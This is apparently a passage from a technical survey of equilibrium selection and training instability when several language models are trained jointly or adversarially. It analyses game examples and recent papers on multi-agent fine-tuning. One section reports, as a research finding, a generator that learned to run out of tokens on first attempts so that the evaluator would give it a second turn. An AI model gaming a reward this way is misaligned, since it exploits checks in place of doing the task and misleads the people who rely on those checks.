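When a team shares one reward, the best outcome also maximizes the potential, but learners can still fail to reach it. The standard example is the climbing game from Claus and Boutilier's *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (1998). Each cell gives the reward both agents receive.

| | B plays a | B plays b | B plays c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
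| **A plays a** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **A plays b** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **A plays c** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Against a partner that plays uniformly, A would average −6.3 with a, −5.7 with b and 1.7 with c. B would average −6.3, −7.7 and 3.7 with the same actions. Both therefore choose c and earn 5. A then does better by switching to b, which raises the reward to 6, and B responds by switching to b, which raises it to 7. They stop there because if only one agent switched to a, the reward would fall to −30. Training with small gradient steps follows the same path.

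A would prefer a only if it expected B to play a with probability above 61%, assuming B split the remaining probability evenly between b and c. The corresponding threshold for B is 65%.

Risk dominance doesn't explain this result, because the better equilibrium is also the risk-dominant one of the pair. At the 11-point equilibrium, an agent that switches alone from a to b loses 41 points. At the 7-point equilibrium, an agent that switches alone from b to a loses 37. If the designer removed plan c, uniform play would lead both agents to a, where they get 11 points. Plan c is part of neither equilibrium, but its presence determines which one they reach. A language model has many safe, mediocre responses that could have the same effect.

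### When agents keep making errors

So far, each agent has always moved towards its better reply. *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) and *The Evolution of Conventions* (Young, 1993) add occasional errors. Agents in the first model reply to what the others currently do, while agents in the second reply to a sample of recent play. In both models, as errors become rarer, a population playing a two-action coordination game spends nearly all of its time at the risk-dominant equilibrium. An equilibrium is called stochastically stable if the share of time the population spends there does not shrink to zero as the error rate does.

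This is because some equilibria take more errors to leave than others. *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang, 2026) analyses a version in which one randomly chosen agent revises its action at a time. Suppose ten agents play the stag hunt above. If all of them hunt stag, four errors bring the share of stag hunters down to 0.6, below the 2/3 threshold, and hare becomes the best reply. If all of them hunt hare, it takes seven errors to make stag the best reply. With an error rate of ε, the long-run odds of finding the population at stag are roughly ε³, which is one in a million when the error rate is 1%.

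Reaching the long-run equilibrium can take a very long time, however. An agent that errs goes back to stag the next time it revises, so the four errors have to overlap. At an error rate of 1%, such an overlap takes about 1.3 million revisions on average. If fine-tuning were this slow to change equilibrium, a run of a few hundred updates would end in the basin where it started.

With only two agents, a single error can move the pair from either equilibrium to the other, so the outcome depends on which error is more likely. Mohammadi and colleagues also consider agents that make an error less often when it would reduce their payoff more. Under that rule, the hunters would leave joint stag more often than joint hare, because the error reduces the payoff by 1 instead of 2.

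### Attitudes to risk

All of these agents care only about their average reward. Mohammadi and colleagues instead let them value an uncertain reward R as

(1/β) · log E[exp(β·R)].

When β is positive, the agent gives good outcomes more weight than their probabilities warrant, so it is risk-seeking. When β is negative, it gives bad outcomes more weight and is risk-averse. As β approaches zero, the value approaches the ordinary average.

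In the stag hunt above, this changes how likely the partner must be to hunt stag for stag to be worth hunting. The threshold is 0.96 at β = −1, 0.67 at β = 0 and 0.16 at β = 1, and it falls to 1/2 at a β of about 0.28. Mohammadi and colleagues prove that in large populations, agents with a β above such a cutoff select the payoff-dominant equilibrium, and agents below it select the maximin equilibrium, the one whose action has the better worst case. In this game the maximin action is hare, which never earns less than 2. If the same equilibrium is both payoff-dominant and maximin, agents select it whatever their attitude to risk.

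Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, trained agents on a stag hunt played on a 9 × 9 grid. Agents with a risk parameter τ of 0.5 or more settled on stag, with team returns near 60. Agents with τ of 0.05 or less settled on hare, with returns near 20. The paper uses "risk-averse" in two opposite ways. Under its formal definition, agents approach risk neutrality as τ approaches zero and become more risk-averse as τ grows, but in its discussion of the experiments, the low-τ agents are described as more risk-averse. The second reading fits the results better, because the paper's risk-neutral baselines also settled on stag. On that reading, the results are consistent with those of Mohammadi and colleagues.

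Gonzales and colleagues also call hare the risk-dominant outcome. But with their payoffs (4 for joint stag, 2 for hare whatever the partner does, 0 for lone stag), a player who deviates alone from either equilibrium loses 2, so neither is risk-dominant. In such a tie, details of the learners can determine which equilibrium they reach. *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026) simulated another stag hunt with a threshold of 1/2. Most pairings of different types of learner settled on stag, but pairs of the type it labels "AI" settled on hare.

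Risk aversion can also increase cooperation. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, study agents that each receive a shared reward minus a penalty for their own effort. An agent evaluates its policy against an imagined partner chosen to maximize damage minus a penalty for deviating from the real partner's policy. This is the same formula as before with τ = −β, so a larger τ means more risk aversion.

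In one example, two robots push an object towards a target at distance ā. Each pushes with an average force of ā/(3 − τε), where τ is the degree of risk aversion and ε is the strength of an entropy bonus. Without risk aversion, each contributes ā/3 and the object falls short by a third of the distance. At τε = 0.5, each contributes 0.4ā and the shortfall is a fifth. A risk-averse agent does more itself because the more it relies on its partner, the more it loses if the partner stops.

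The two results are consistent because the games differ. An agent's own effort becomes more valuable when its partner might stop helping to push, whereas effort spent hunting stag is wasted if the partner stops hunting too. A designer who wants to use risk aversion needs to know which kind of game the agents are playing.

### What pretraining contributes

Released language models start with very different behavior, especially in how often they cooperate. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had 25 models make 826,990 decisions across 38 games. Coordination rates ranged from 62% to 85%. In games such as the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. A later section covers training on repeated dilemmas.

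These tendencies also change between versions. Cooperation fell from 50.3% to 1.5% between OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Nano, and rose from 8.3% to 56.8% between Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash. If the starting point decides the outcome, the same training procedure could lead to a different equilibrium when the base model is replaced. Affonso didn't train the models further, so the study shows only that the starting points differ.

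The role of the KL penalty is also an inference. When training begins, each agent's policy equals the reference policy, so the gradient of the penalty is zero. The first step therefore follows the reward gradient alone, and the penalty only limits how far the agents move. In the stag hunt, two agents that start with a probability of 0.6 for stag move towards hare with or without a penalty. With a coefficient of 1, the probability of stag settles at 0.41, and with 0.04, the agents hunt hare almost every time. A penalty can keep agents near a good starting point, but it can't move them out of a bad basin if the reference policy is in that basin too.

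Agents built on the same base model may also share conventions, which would help them make the same choice among equally good options. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of coordination in more than 20 models with 28 multiple-choice questions, where players succeed if they choose the same answer without communicating. The questions came from earlier experiments with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. The models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, where people often relied on cultural associations. Groups of models from the same family coordinated substantially better than mixed groups.

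Some of these conventions are fragile. More reasoning didn't improve coordination, and GPT-oss-120B often wrote a long rationale and then picked something arbitrary, such as the first option on the list. Two copies that pick the first option would agree only if they saw the options in the same order. Aharon and colleagues show that related models share conventions before any joint training. We don't yet know whether those conventions survive fine-tuning, or whether they determine which equilibrium it reaches.

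Shared conventions don't help when the players need to do different things, as in the sharing game and in chicken, where two drivers head towards each other. Chicken has two equilibria without randomisation, and in each, one driver swerves while the other stays on course.

### Fine-tuning on classic games

*Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs* (Huh and Mohapatra, 2025) compares how Gemma 3, a 12-billion-parameter model, played five games before and after fine-tuning. The games included the stag hunt, chicken and the battle of the sexes (in which the players want to meet but prefer different venues). In the basic experiment, which covered 16 training runs with 50 games each, the players couldn't communicate or remember earlier games.

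Before fine-tuning, the players rarely chose equilibrium strategies. Afterwards they chose them much more often, and when they had to coordinate on one of several equilibria, they tended to settle on the same one each time. They still struggled with the game of Chicken, even when they could talk before playing. They reached its equilibria reliably only after a second fine-tuned model, acting as a game designer, added short instructions to their prompts.

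This shows that fine-tuning can make a choice of equilibrium consistent, but it is much weaker evidence about which equilibrium independent learners would reach, for two reasons. First, all players shared the same trained weights, which may also help explain the trouble with chicken. Second, the training rewarded them for playing equilibrium strategies, not just for earning points in the game. For example, the trainer told a player what its partner had chosen and rewarded it for naming the action that the target solution called for. Another part of the training favored joint strategies that belonged to the target solution and broke ties by criteria such as stability or higher individual payoffs, and such a tie-break can itself select the equilibrium.

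Huh and Mohapatra also paired players from different training runs. These pairs still reached their targets, but they had two rounds of conversation first, and in chicken they also had the designer's added instructions. The test doesn't show whether separate runs had learned the same convention or the players agreed on one as they talked.

### Making the equilibrium unique

A designer could try to ensure that there is only one equilibrium. In *DICE*, Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that teams of language models are often unstable because several ways of coordinating are self-consistent and nothing in the system determines which one the agents use. They add an entropy bonus to each agent's reward, which can also stop cycling in zero-sum games. At equilibrium, the probability of each action is again proportional to exp(its expected return/α), where the temperature α sets the strength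 of the bonus and may differ between agents and states.

Xie and colleagues prove that this equilibrium is unique if the lowest temperature exceeds a coupling constant, L_c, which measures how strongly the agents' policies affect one another's incentives. Under further smoothness conditions, small updates converge to it at a geometric rate.

The paper illustrates the theorem with a game in which two agents earn 1 if both play L, 0.7 if both play R and 0 if they differ. At low temperatures the game has three equilibria. Above about 0.261 it has only one, in which the agents mostly play L. The paper describes a game with L_c = 0 as fully cooperative, but this game is fully cooperative and still needs a substantial temperature to have a single equilibrium.

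The example can't show that the bonus selects the equilibrium a designer wants, because L is both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant. The stag hunt is a better test. With the entropy bonus, an equilibrium in which both agents hunt stag with probability p must satisfy

log(p/(1 − p)) = (3p − 2)/α.

At p = 1/2, the left side is 0 and the right side is negative. As p approaches 0, the left side falls without limit and the right side doesn't. The two sides must therefore be equal at some p below 1/2, whatever the temperature, so if there is only one equilibrium, the agents hunt hare more often than stag in it. The stag equilibrium disappears at a temperature of about 0.32. Just above that temperature, the agents hunt stag about 0.2% of the time in the only remaining equilibrium, and each earns about 2 instead of 4.

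The guarantee on regret, the team's accumulated shortfall against a reference policy, has the same limitation. Xie and colleagues use the better of two equilibria as the reference when they show that unstable selection harms the team. When they prove that their own method has bounded regret, the reference is instead the equilibrium that the entropy bonus selects. Two agents that settled on hare immediately would satisfy the bound, even though each would earn 2 points less per game than at the better equilibrium.

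The experiments give better evidence that training is stable than about which equilibrium it selects. They used a text version of Hanabi with two frozen 4-billion-parameter models, and trained only a small added network that chose high-level actions and sampling settings. The estimated margin between the temperature and the coupling constant became positive after about 20 iterations and levelled off at 0.074. Learning kept oscillating without the bonus, but with it the gap to the target shrank exponentially.

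The runs that fine-tuned the language models themselves scored an average of 8.5 percentage points higher than other fine-tuning methods across six reasoning and planning benchmarks. Xie and colleagues didn't check the uniqueness condition in these runs because estimating the coupling would have been impractical. They monitored drift in the policies instead, and they note that low drift doesn't prove uniqueness. The temperatures were 0.01 and 0.1, below the 0.261 that the two-action game needs, but they applied to single tokens, so the values aren't directly comparable. A coordinator also sent every agent the same short strategy message, which could itself determine which equilibrium they reached. The higher accuracy therefore doesn't show that the entropy bonus determined the equilibrium.

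An entropy bonus is equivalent to a KL penalty towards uniform play, so a designer could use a different reference policy instead. The table gives the probability of hunting stag at each stable equilibrium of the stag hunt, with the penalty pulling towards either uniform play or a pretrained policy that hunts stag with probability 0.8.

| Strength of the pull | Towards 0.5 | Towards 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
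| 0.04 | 0.00 or 1.00 | 0.00 or 1.00 |
| 0.4 | 0.01 | 0.03 or 0.98 |
| 0.6 | 0.04 | 0.94 |

With a reference of 0.8, the hare equilibrium disappears once the penalty's strength exceeds about 0.51. Only one equilibrium then remains, and the reference determines which. On this reward scale, 0.51 is more than twelve times the coefficient of 0.04 that *DeepSeekMath* used. At 0.04 both equilibria remain, and the agents' starting policies determine which one training reaches.

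## Does training several language models at once make the training unstable?

Training several language models at once is often unstable, but where researchers have traced the cause, it has mostly been the training procedure rather than the other models learning at the same time.

Suppose one model writes a helper function and another writes the main function that calls it. If an update leads the first model to write a helper that returns text instead of a number, a main function that used to pass its tests now fails. This is true nonstationarity, because the second model's best response changed when its partner changed. But if the training code scales the second model's updates by a statistic that suits only the first, those updates can be far too large even if the first model never changes. The reward curve may look the same in both cases.

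Two kinds of experiment can distinguish failures caused by a partner that is still learning from failures with other causes. If a run still fails after the trainer freezes or removes the partner, the partner's learning wasn't necessary for the failure. If all the agents keep learning and a change to the training code fixes the run, the partner's learning wasn't enough to cause the failure by itself.

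Teams with a common reward are the best setting for studying whether training several models at once causes instability. Their members have no conflicting interests, and small enough gradient steps should raise the shared reward, so instability there needs another explanation.

### Data that go stale

In many teams of language models, the agents take turns adding to a shared text. For example, a planner writes a plan, a solver reads it and adds a solution, and a checker reads both. A trainer can update these agents one at a time and, to save computation, reuse a single batch of conversations for every update. *TeamTR* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows why reusing the batch becomes a bigger problem as the team grows. By the time the trainer reaches the checker, the planner and solver have changed, so the saved conversations no longer resemble what the checker will read.

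They cap the KL divergence between an agent's old and new policies at δ for each update. One update can shift the average of any bounded quantity over the situations the team meets by an amount proportional to √δ. These shifts add up, so later agents learn from staler data. The third agent's data is out of date by two updates, and the eighth agent's by seven.

Xie and colleagues then derive a lower bound on how much the team improves once all n agents have had an update. The bound equals the estimated gains minus an allowance for estimation error and a penalty for shifting data:

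penalty with saved data = c·√δ·(1 + 2 + … + n) = c·√δ·n(n + 1)/2

penalty with fresh data = c·√δ·n

Here c = √2·γ·A_max/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor and A_max is the largest possible advantage. For a team of three, the penalty is 6c·√δ with saved data and 3c·√δ with fresh data. For a team of eight, it is 36c·√δ with saved data and 8c·√δ with fresh data.

The remedy, also called TeamTR, generates new conversations after each agent's update and keeps every update within the cap. While one agent learns, the others stay fixed, and the data reflect their current behavior.

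The bound is very loose. With γ = 0.9, advantages of at most 1 and the δ of 0.01 that Xie and colleagues use, the penalty for a team of three is about 38 even with fresh data. If rewards are at most 1 per step, the team's return can't exceed 10. The bound's useful prediction is how the problem grows with team size, which they measured directly. For teams of 1.7-billion-parameter models on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, they compared an update's estimated gain on saved data with its estimated gain on fresh data. The difference grew with team size to the power 1.94 in ordinary sequential training and to the power 1.07 under TeamTR. At eight agents, the team trained on saved data solved 58.7% of the problems and the TeamTR team solved 87.9%.

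They also tested a team of three 8-billion-parameter models with parts of the method removed, using problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition.

| Version | Accuracy | Difference between saved-data and fresh-data estimates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full TeamTR | 88.1% | 0.08 |
| Fresh data only after every second update | 79.3% | 0.18 |
| Saved data throughout | 71.1% | 0.31 |
| No cap on the size of updates | 68.3% | 0.42 |

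Removing the cap did at least as much damage as reusing old data. This fits the two-task game from an earlier section, where agents with a common reward lowered it by moving too far at once. The full method, which generates fresh data, used only 11% more tokens than training on saved data.

The harm comes from reusing old conversations, which become stale because updating the earlier agents changes what the later agents read. When the trainer stopped reusing them, the team became much more stable, even though every agent was still learning. The ablations don't test updating all the agents simultaneously from one fresh batch, which is a common way to train, so they don't show how much damage simultaneous updates do.

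TeamTR's guarantee covers only teams that take turns. *SAT* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proves the same linear growth for agents that may act at the same time, provided the trainer still updates them one by one and caps the change in every state.

### One baseline for agents with different jobs

Converting rewards into advantages can also destabilise a team's training. With GRPO, the trainer may compute one advantage per attempt, using the whole group's mean and standard deviation, and apply it to everything every agent wrote in that attempt. This causes problems when some agents act more often in some attempts than in others.

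Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. MAS*, study a search team in which a verifier decides whether the team needs more evidence, a search agent looks for it and an answer agent writes the reply. Let μ and σ be the mean and standard deviation of the reward over the group's attempts, and let μ_k and σ_k be the same statistics over agent k's outputs, so that an attempt in which agent k acts four times counts four times. The lemma gives the average squared length of agent k's gradient as

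E‖g_k‖² = E‖z_k‖² × (σ_k² + (μ_k − μ)²)/σ² + Δ_k.

The vector z_k is the gradient before the advantage scales it. Δ_k corrects for any correlation between the reward and the size of z_k, which Feng and colleagues report is usually small. The trainer's choice of baseline controls the fraction in the middle.

For example, suppose the team makes five attempts at a question and four succeed. The mean reward is 0.8 and the standard deviation 0.4, so a success has an advantage of +0.5 and a failure −2. The verifier calls the search agent once in each of two successful attempts and four times in the failed one. Of the search agent's six outputs, two carry a reward of 1 and four a reward of 0. Its own mean is therefore 0.33 and its variance 0.222, and the scaling factor is

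(0.222 + 0.218)/0.16 = 2.75.

The search agent's gradients are about 1.7 times as long as they would be with a factor of 1. Normalising each agent's rewards with that agent's own mean and standard deviation fixes this. The search agent's advantages then become +1.41 for a success and −0.71 for a failure, and the factor is exactly 1.

Under the formula, the problem should be absent when the factor is 1. This happens when an agent acts equally often in every attempt, because its statistics then match the group's. With pass-or-fail rewards, it also happens when exactly half the attempts succeed, because every advantage is then +1 or −1. The factor is largest when an agent acts mainly in attempts with a rare outcome, such as failure on an easy question.

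Even a frozen verifier would produce the same factor if it called the search agent just as irregularly. Learning can make the mismatch worse, though, because changes in the verifier's behavior also change how often the search agent acts.

Feng and colleagues compared the two baselines in four mathematics settings and four search settings, with shared and separate weights. Average accuracy rose from 57.6% to 60.8% in mathematics and from 34.7% to 40.0% in search, and the spikes in gradient size largely disappeared. Most of the search gain came from one setting, in which three separate 7-billion-parameter models improved from 28.0% to 43.8%. Accuracy in the other three rose by between 1 and 2.5 points.

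With per-agent normalisation, the three models trained together did slightly better than a single model trained alone, which reached 42.1%. With the group-wide baseline, they reached only 28.0% and stopped calling the search agent altogether, a problem discussed in a later section. All three models were learning in both cases, so nonstationarity alone doesn't explain the low score. Switching only the standard deviation to per-agent was enough to reach 42.9%, while switching only the mean gave 39.1%.

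### Thirty-six training runs

Zeng and colleagues normalised rewards separately for each role from the start, so the mismatch that Feng and colleagues describe doesn't explain what went wrong in their runs. They trained three kinds of team:

- In the evaluator workflow, a generator answers and an evaluator accepts the answer or sends it back, for up to three attempts on mathematics problems.
- In the voting workflow, three voters answer independently and an aggregator settles on a final answer.
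- In the orchestrator workflow, an orchestrator writes a plan, three workers attempt the problem and a synthesizer writes the final answer.

Each team trained on mathematics and on code, at three sizes of Qwen3 (0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters), and with either one shared adapter or a separate adapter for each type of role, for a total of 36 configurations. Even in the runs with separate adapters, all voters shared one adapter, as did all workers. The common reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, with no KL penalty.

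The most useful control is a model that Zeng and colleagues trained alone with ordinary reinforcement learning and then placed in every role of the same workflow. It has the same opportunities to retry or vote, but it never trained with a partner. The table gives accuracy on mathematics at each run's best checkpoint in the first 300 steps.

| Workflow | Size | Trained alone, then placed in every role | Trained together, separate adapters | Trained together, shared adapter |
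| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluator | 0.6B | 32.8% | 39.5% | 29.5% |
| Evaluator | 1.7B | 48.4% | 57.6% | 50.5% |
| Evaluator | 4B | 71.9% | 75.2% | 65.8% |
| Voting | 0.6B | 32.1% | 28.5% | 28.3% |
| Voting | 1.7B | 50.2% | 50.9% | 46.5% |
| Voting | 4B | 71.0% | 68.1% | 59.4% |
| Orchestrator | 0.6B | 37.7% | 36.0% | 31.6% |
| Orchestrator | 1.7B | 58.5% | 55.5% | 52.3% |
| Orchestrator | 4B | 76.1% | 67.9% | 69.6% |

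Every team scored higher after training, but only the evaluator workflow with separate adapters clearly beat the model trained alone. It did so at all three sizes in mathematics and at the two smaller sizes in code. At 4 billion parameters in code, it scored 9 points lower than that model.

Voters, workers and generators also answered less accurately on their own than the model trained alone, by about 9 to 12 points on average in mathematics. This is partly because the roles shared a common reward. Between 25% and 36% of the rewarded outputs from these roles were wrong, and earned the reward only because another role made the episode succeed. When Zeng and colleagues instead rewarded each voter for its own answer, the voters still did worse than the model trained alone, but by less.

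### A strategy that needs a partner

The evaluator workflow did best because its two roles learned to rely on each other. The evaluator learned to send back answers that had hit the limit of 5,120 tokens per response, and the generator learned to finish a first attempt mainly when it was likely to be right.

The change is clearest at 4 billion parameters. Before training, 4% of first attempts ran out of tokens and 47% were correct. Near the end, 60% ran out and 40% were correct, but the attempts that finished were correct 98% of the time. The evaluator sent back nearly all the unfinished attempts, and the generator then solved 60% of those. Final accuracy rose from 48% to 75%. The reward encourages the generator to run out of tokens on its first attempt, because the evaluator usually accepts a finished answer, right or wrong, but gives the generator another turn after an unfinished one.

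Here one agent's best response depends on the other agent. When Zeng and colleagues replaced the trained evaluator with a rule that accepts every first attempt, accuracy fell from 75.2% to 40.0%. A generator trained to work with the original evaluator would do badly with a more lenient one.

They also tried a rule that sends back every unfinished attempt and accepts everything else. At the two larger sizes, it did about as well as the trained evaluator. This comparison partly tests whether the evaluator could gain by deviating. They found no clear gain, but they tried only a handful of alternatives. At 0.6 billion parameters, the trained evaluator did better than the rule (39.5% against 34.3%), apparently because its feedback often contained the correct answer.

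Part of the team's advantage over a model trained alone comes from the token limit. When the model trained alone could use up to 15,360 tokens in a single response, it scored 76.3% at the largest size, slightly above the team. At 0.6 billion parameters it scored 34.6%, still about 5 points below the team.

### Who gets the gradient

As an earlier section mentioned, shared adapters learned more slowly than separate ones partly because the role with the shortest outputs contributed far more than its share of the gradient. The training code caused this imbalance, not the partners' learning.

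The code averages the loss over the tokens in each output. In the voting team at 1.7 billion parameters, the aggregator wrote 163 tokens on average and each voter wrote 2,241, so each aggregator token counted about 14 times as much as a voter token. The aggregator wrote one output in four but accounted for 76% to 90% of the gradient. At 4 billion parameters, its share was 91% to 96%. The voters, which had to solve the problems, had little influence over the weights they shared with the aggregator.

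Giving longer outputs more weight reduced the number of training steps the shared adapter needed to reach 90% of its improvement from 281 to 136. Separate adapters needed 109. In code, where the two roles wrote outputs of similar length, their shares were close to even without the extra weight.

The aggregator's gradient was just as dominant in the run with separate adapters, but it did no harm there because it changed only the aggregator's own weights.

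### A decline without a partner

With separate adapters, accuracy in five of the mathematics runs rose to a peak and then clearly fell. The voting team at 1.7 billion parameters dropped from 50.9% at step 190 to 40.7% at step 300, and the one at 4 billion dropped from 68.1% to 54.9%. Accuracy on the training problems fell too, which rules out simple overfitting. The shared versions at 1.7 billion parameters stayed near their peaks.

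This looks like the effect of nonstationarity, in which separate learners keep adapting to one another and their performance collapses, while a shared policy remains stable. Zeng and colleagues tested that explanation with several variations on the voting team at 1.7 billion parameters.

| Run | Peak accuracy | Step of peak | Change by the end of the run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate adapters | 50.9% | 190 | −10.2 points |
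| Separate adapters, each voter rewarded for its own answer | 56.0% | 190 | −8.3 |
| Voter role trained alone, with no aggregator | 50.2% | 170 | −7.4 |
| Separate adapters, merged optimizer steps | 60.9% | 470 | −2.0 |
| Shared adapter | 48.6% | 400 | −0.9 |
| Shared adapter, longer outputs weighted more | 49.2% | 190 | −14.5 |

The run with no aggregator is the critical one. It had only one role, and the trainer scored each answer separately, so the model had no partner. Accuracy still fell by 7.4 points.

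The code took one optimizer step, a single change to the weights, for every 512 outputs. In each training step the aggregator produced 512 outputs and the three voters produced 1,536 in total, so the voters' adapter changed three times while the aggregator's changed once. The run with merged steps combined the voters' three changes into one and left the aggregator's training as it was. In that run, accuracy kept rising well past the point where the original run had peaked, and the small drop at the end was within the noise.

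So a partner that changed during training was neither necessary for the decline nor enough to produce it over the same number of training steps. The decline occurred in the voters' own adapter. By step 290 of the original run, the entropy of its outputs had risen to about 12 times its early level, and by step 300 nearly half its answers hit the token limit. The shared adapter remained stable only while the aggregator dominated its gradient. After reweighting gave the voters more influence, the shared adapter learned faster and then declined too.

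Merging the three optimizer steps into one may only postpone the instability. The merged run ended after 500 optimizer steps on the voters' adapter, whereas the original run had taken 570 by the time it peaked, so Zeng and colleagues describe the result as a delay. Merging also changed the mix of outputs in each step. The code sorted outputs by length before splitting them, so each of the three separate steps used outputs of similar length, while the merged step used all of them. The experiment doesn't show which of the two changes helped.

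All of these results come from one seed per run, models of at most 4 billion parameters, and tasks without tools or long interactions. Several of the smaller differences in the main table could be noise. The control runs cover only the voting team, at one size, in mathematics.

### What is left for nonstationarity to explain

One of the five declines has no such control. The evaluator team at 1.7 billion parameters fell from 57.6% at step 260 to about 54% at step 370. The team has no parallel voters or workers, and its generator's entropy didn't rise. Over the same period the evaluator became more lenient. It accepted about 1% of wrong, unfinished first attempts at the peak and 10% by step 370, while the generator still left more than half its first attempts unfinished.

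An agent drifting away from the behavior its partner relies on would produce this pattern, but that drift can explain only part of the loss. The generator was solving about 31% of the unfinished attempts the evaluator returned. At that rate, if the evaluator had also returned the 73 unfinished attempts it wrongly accepted, the team would have solved about 23 more of the 1,412 problems, or 1.6 percentage points. The rest of the decline must have another cause, such as the generator getting worse at completing its attempts.

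Separate learners can also train together without trouble. Liu and colleagues' method, MAGRPO, trains separate models on a joint score and, unlike standard GRPO, doesn't divide by a standard deviation. Across ten runs on each writing task, the total reward rose while both models kept learning. In the summarising task, the two models' styles drifted apart for about the first 100 steps and then came back together. *MAPoRL* (2025) also trains agents jointly, with a separate adapter for each.

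Liu and colleagues attributed the instability they did see to the data. Some of their coding problems, such as finding the length of a string, can't usefully be split between two agents, and the main function tended to just wrap the helper. On problems that could sensibly be divided, rewards were higher and varied less between runs. However, these agents exchange at most a couple of turns, so neither has much opportunity to destabilize the other's training.

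Some developers avoid training several models at once by freezing the partners. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the report on a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, describes training an orchestrator while its sub-agents stay fixed. Zeng and colleagues attribute this choice to unclear credit assignment and unstable training. Freezing the sub-agents removes nonstationarity, since the orchestrator then faces a fixed environment. It also removes the sub-agents' optimizer steps and any competition for a shared gradient, so a stable run with frozen partners doesn't show which of these had caused the instability.

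Freezing also has a drawback, because the learning agent finds a good response to its partner's current behavior, but that behavior may be far from a good response in return. In the evaluator team at 1.7 billion parameters, the untrained evaluator accepted all 49 wrong, unfinished answers it received, so a generator trained against a frozen copy of it would never have discovered that an unfinished attempt could earn a second turn. TeamTR is a compromise because it holds the partners fixed for only one update at a time.

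A trainer could isolate the effect of nonstationarity by running the same code twice from the same checkpoint, once with the partner learning and once with it frozen, in a team where each agent's best response depends heavily on the other. The voting controls come close to this, but the aggregator in that team does little more than report the most common answer, so a voter's best response hardly depends on it. The controls therefore rule out learning partners as the cause of instability only in a team where partners have little influence on each other. The evaluator team, where partners have much more influence, has not yet been tested this way.

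## Do language models trained as adversaries reach the balance their designers want?

Nobody has shown that language models trained as adversaries reach the balance their designers want. Training them against each other has made them better at reasoning tests and harder to trick into unsafe answers. But the studies that report these gains rarely measure exploitability, and outside attacks on trained defenders still find weaknesses that the defenders' training partners missed.

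### One model in both seats

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models to play three zero-sum games against themselves: tic-tac-toe, a simple negotiation game and Kuhn poker. In Kuhn poker, two players each put in one chip and receive one card from a deck of jack, queen and king. Either player may then bet one more chip, and the higher card wins unless someone folds. The prompt specifies which player the model is, and the model writes out its reasoning before giving a move. The reward is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw.

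Since the two seats' rewards cancel, a single baseline for both would be zero, which is a poor estimate when one seat has an advantage. Suppose the first player in tic-tac-toe earns 0.4 on average and the second −0.4. With a baseline of zero, training would tend to reinforce whatever the first player did, good or bad, just because of where it sat. SPIRAL therefore keeps a separate running average for each game and each seat:

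b ← 0.95·b + 0.05·reward

advantage = reward − b.

A win then counts for +0.6 from the first seat and +1.4 from the second. Baselines of this kind reduce the noise in the gradient without changing its average, so they do not change the game or its equilibria. The per-agent normalisation in Dr. MAS follows a similar idea.

Without them, training settled on a degenerate policy. Within about 200 training steps, the model's written reasoning shrank from roughly 2,000 characters to almost nothing, its mathematics score fell from 35% to 12%, and its gradients dropped to near zero.

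With the separate baselines, Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on eight reasoning benchmarks rose from 34.0% to 44.5%, although it had trained only on games. This is evidence of transfer, but not of equilibrium. A model can learn habits that help with mathematics, such as working through cases one by one, and still play poker in a way that a good opponent could exploit.

Much of the gain also appears without self-play. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the same base model on 25,000 winning games by a larger model, it scored 39.7%, achieving more than half of the gain. *GAMESMITH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) expanded the three games into 29 families and used a different set of 13 benchmarks. Training Qwen3-4B-Base to imitate a larger model's games raised its score from 45.5% to 62.5%, and self-play afterwards added only 2.4 points. Most of the gain didn't require games, since imitating the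 same larger model on ordinary reasoning problems gave 60.8%.

### What win rates miss

Liu and colleagues judge how well their models play by win rates. Against a copy of itself from 16 steps earlier, the model won 52.3% of games at step 16, 51.7% at step 128 and 50.9% at step 384. They interpret this as a sign that the opponent kept getting harder. The figures would look much the same if the model had stopped improving or were slowly cycling, since each policy in a slow cycle is about as strong as the ones just before it. SPIRAL also uses no KL penalty, which could have damped any cycling. *R-Diverse* (2026) reports cycling in related training, where a model that writes questions for another to solve can rotate through the same few types of question from one iteration to the next.

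Results against outside opponents are more informative. After training on all three games, the model won 53.9% of its Kuhn poker games against Gemini 2.0 Flash, up from 21.5%. But an ordinary match can hide a serious weakness. At equilibrium, the second player in Kuhn poker bluffs a third of the time when it holds the jack and the first player has declined to bet. A second player that never makes this bluff but otherwise plays correctly does no worse against a first player that sticks to its own equilibrium policy. A first player that knows about the flaw, however, can fold its queen whenever the second player bets, which raises the first player's average result from −1/18 of a chip per hand to +1/18.

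In one comparison run, *SPIRAL* trained a model against a frozen copy of Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, and the model's win rate rose from zero to 62.5%. This was close to the right test because it was a search for a profitable deviation, but it measured Gemini's weaknesses rather than those of the self-played model. *MARSHAL* (2025), a similar system, also scores its models by their returns in play, not by how much an opponent trained to beat them could win.

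### A safety guarantee at equilibrium

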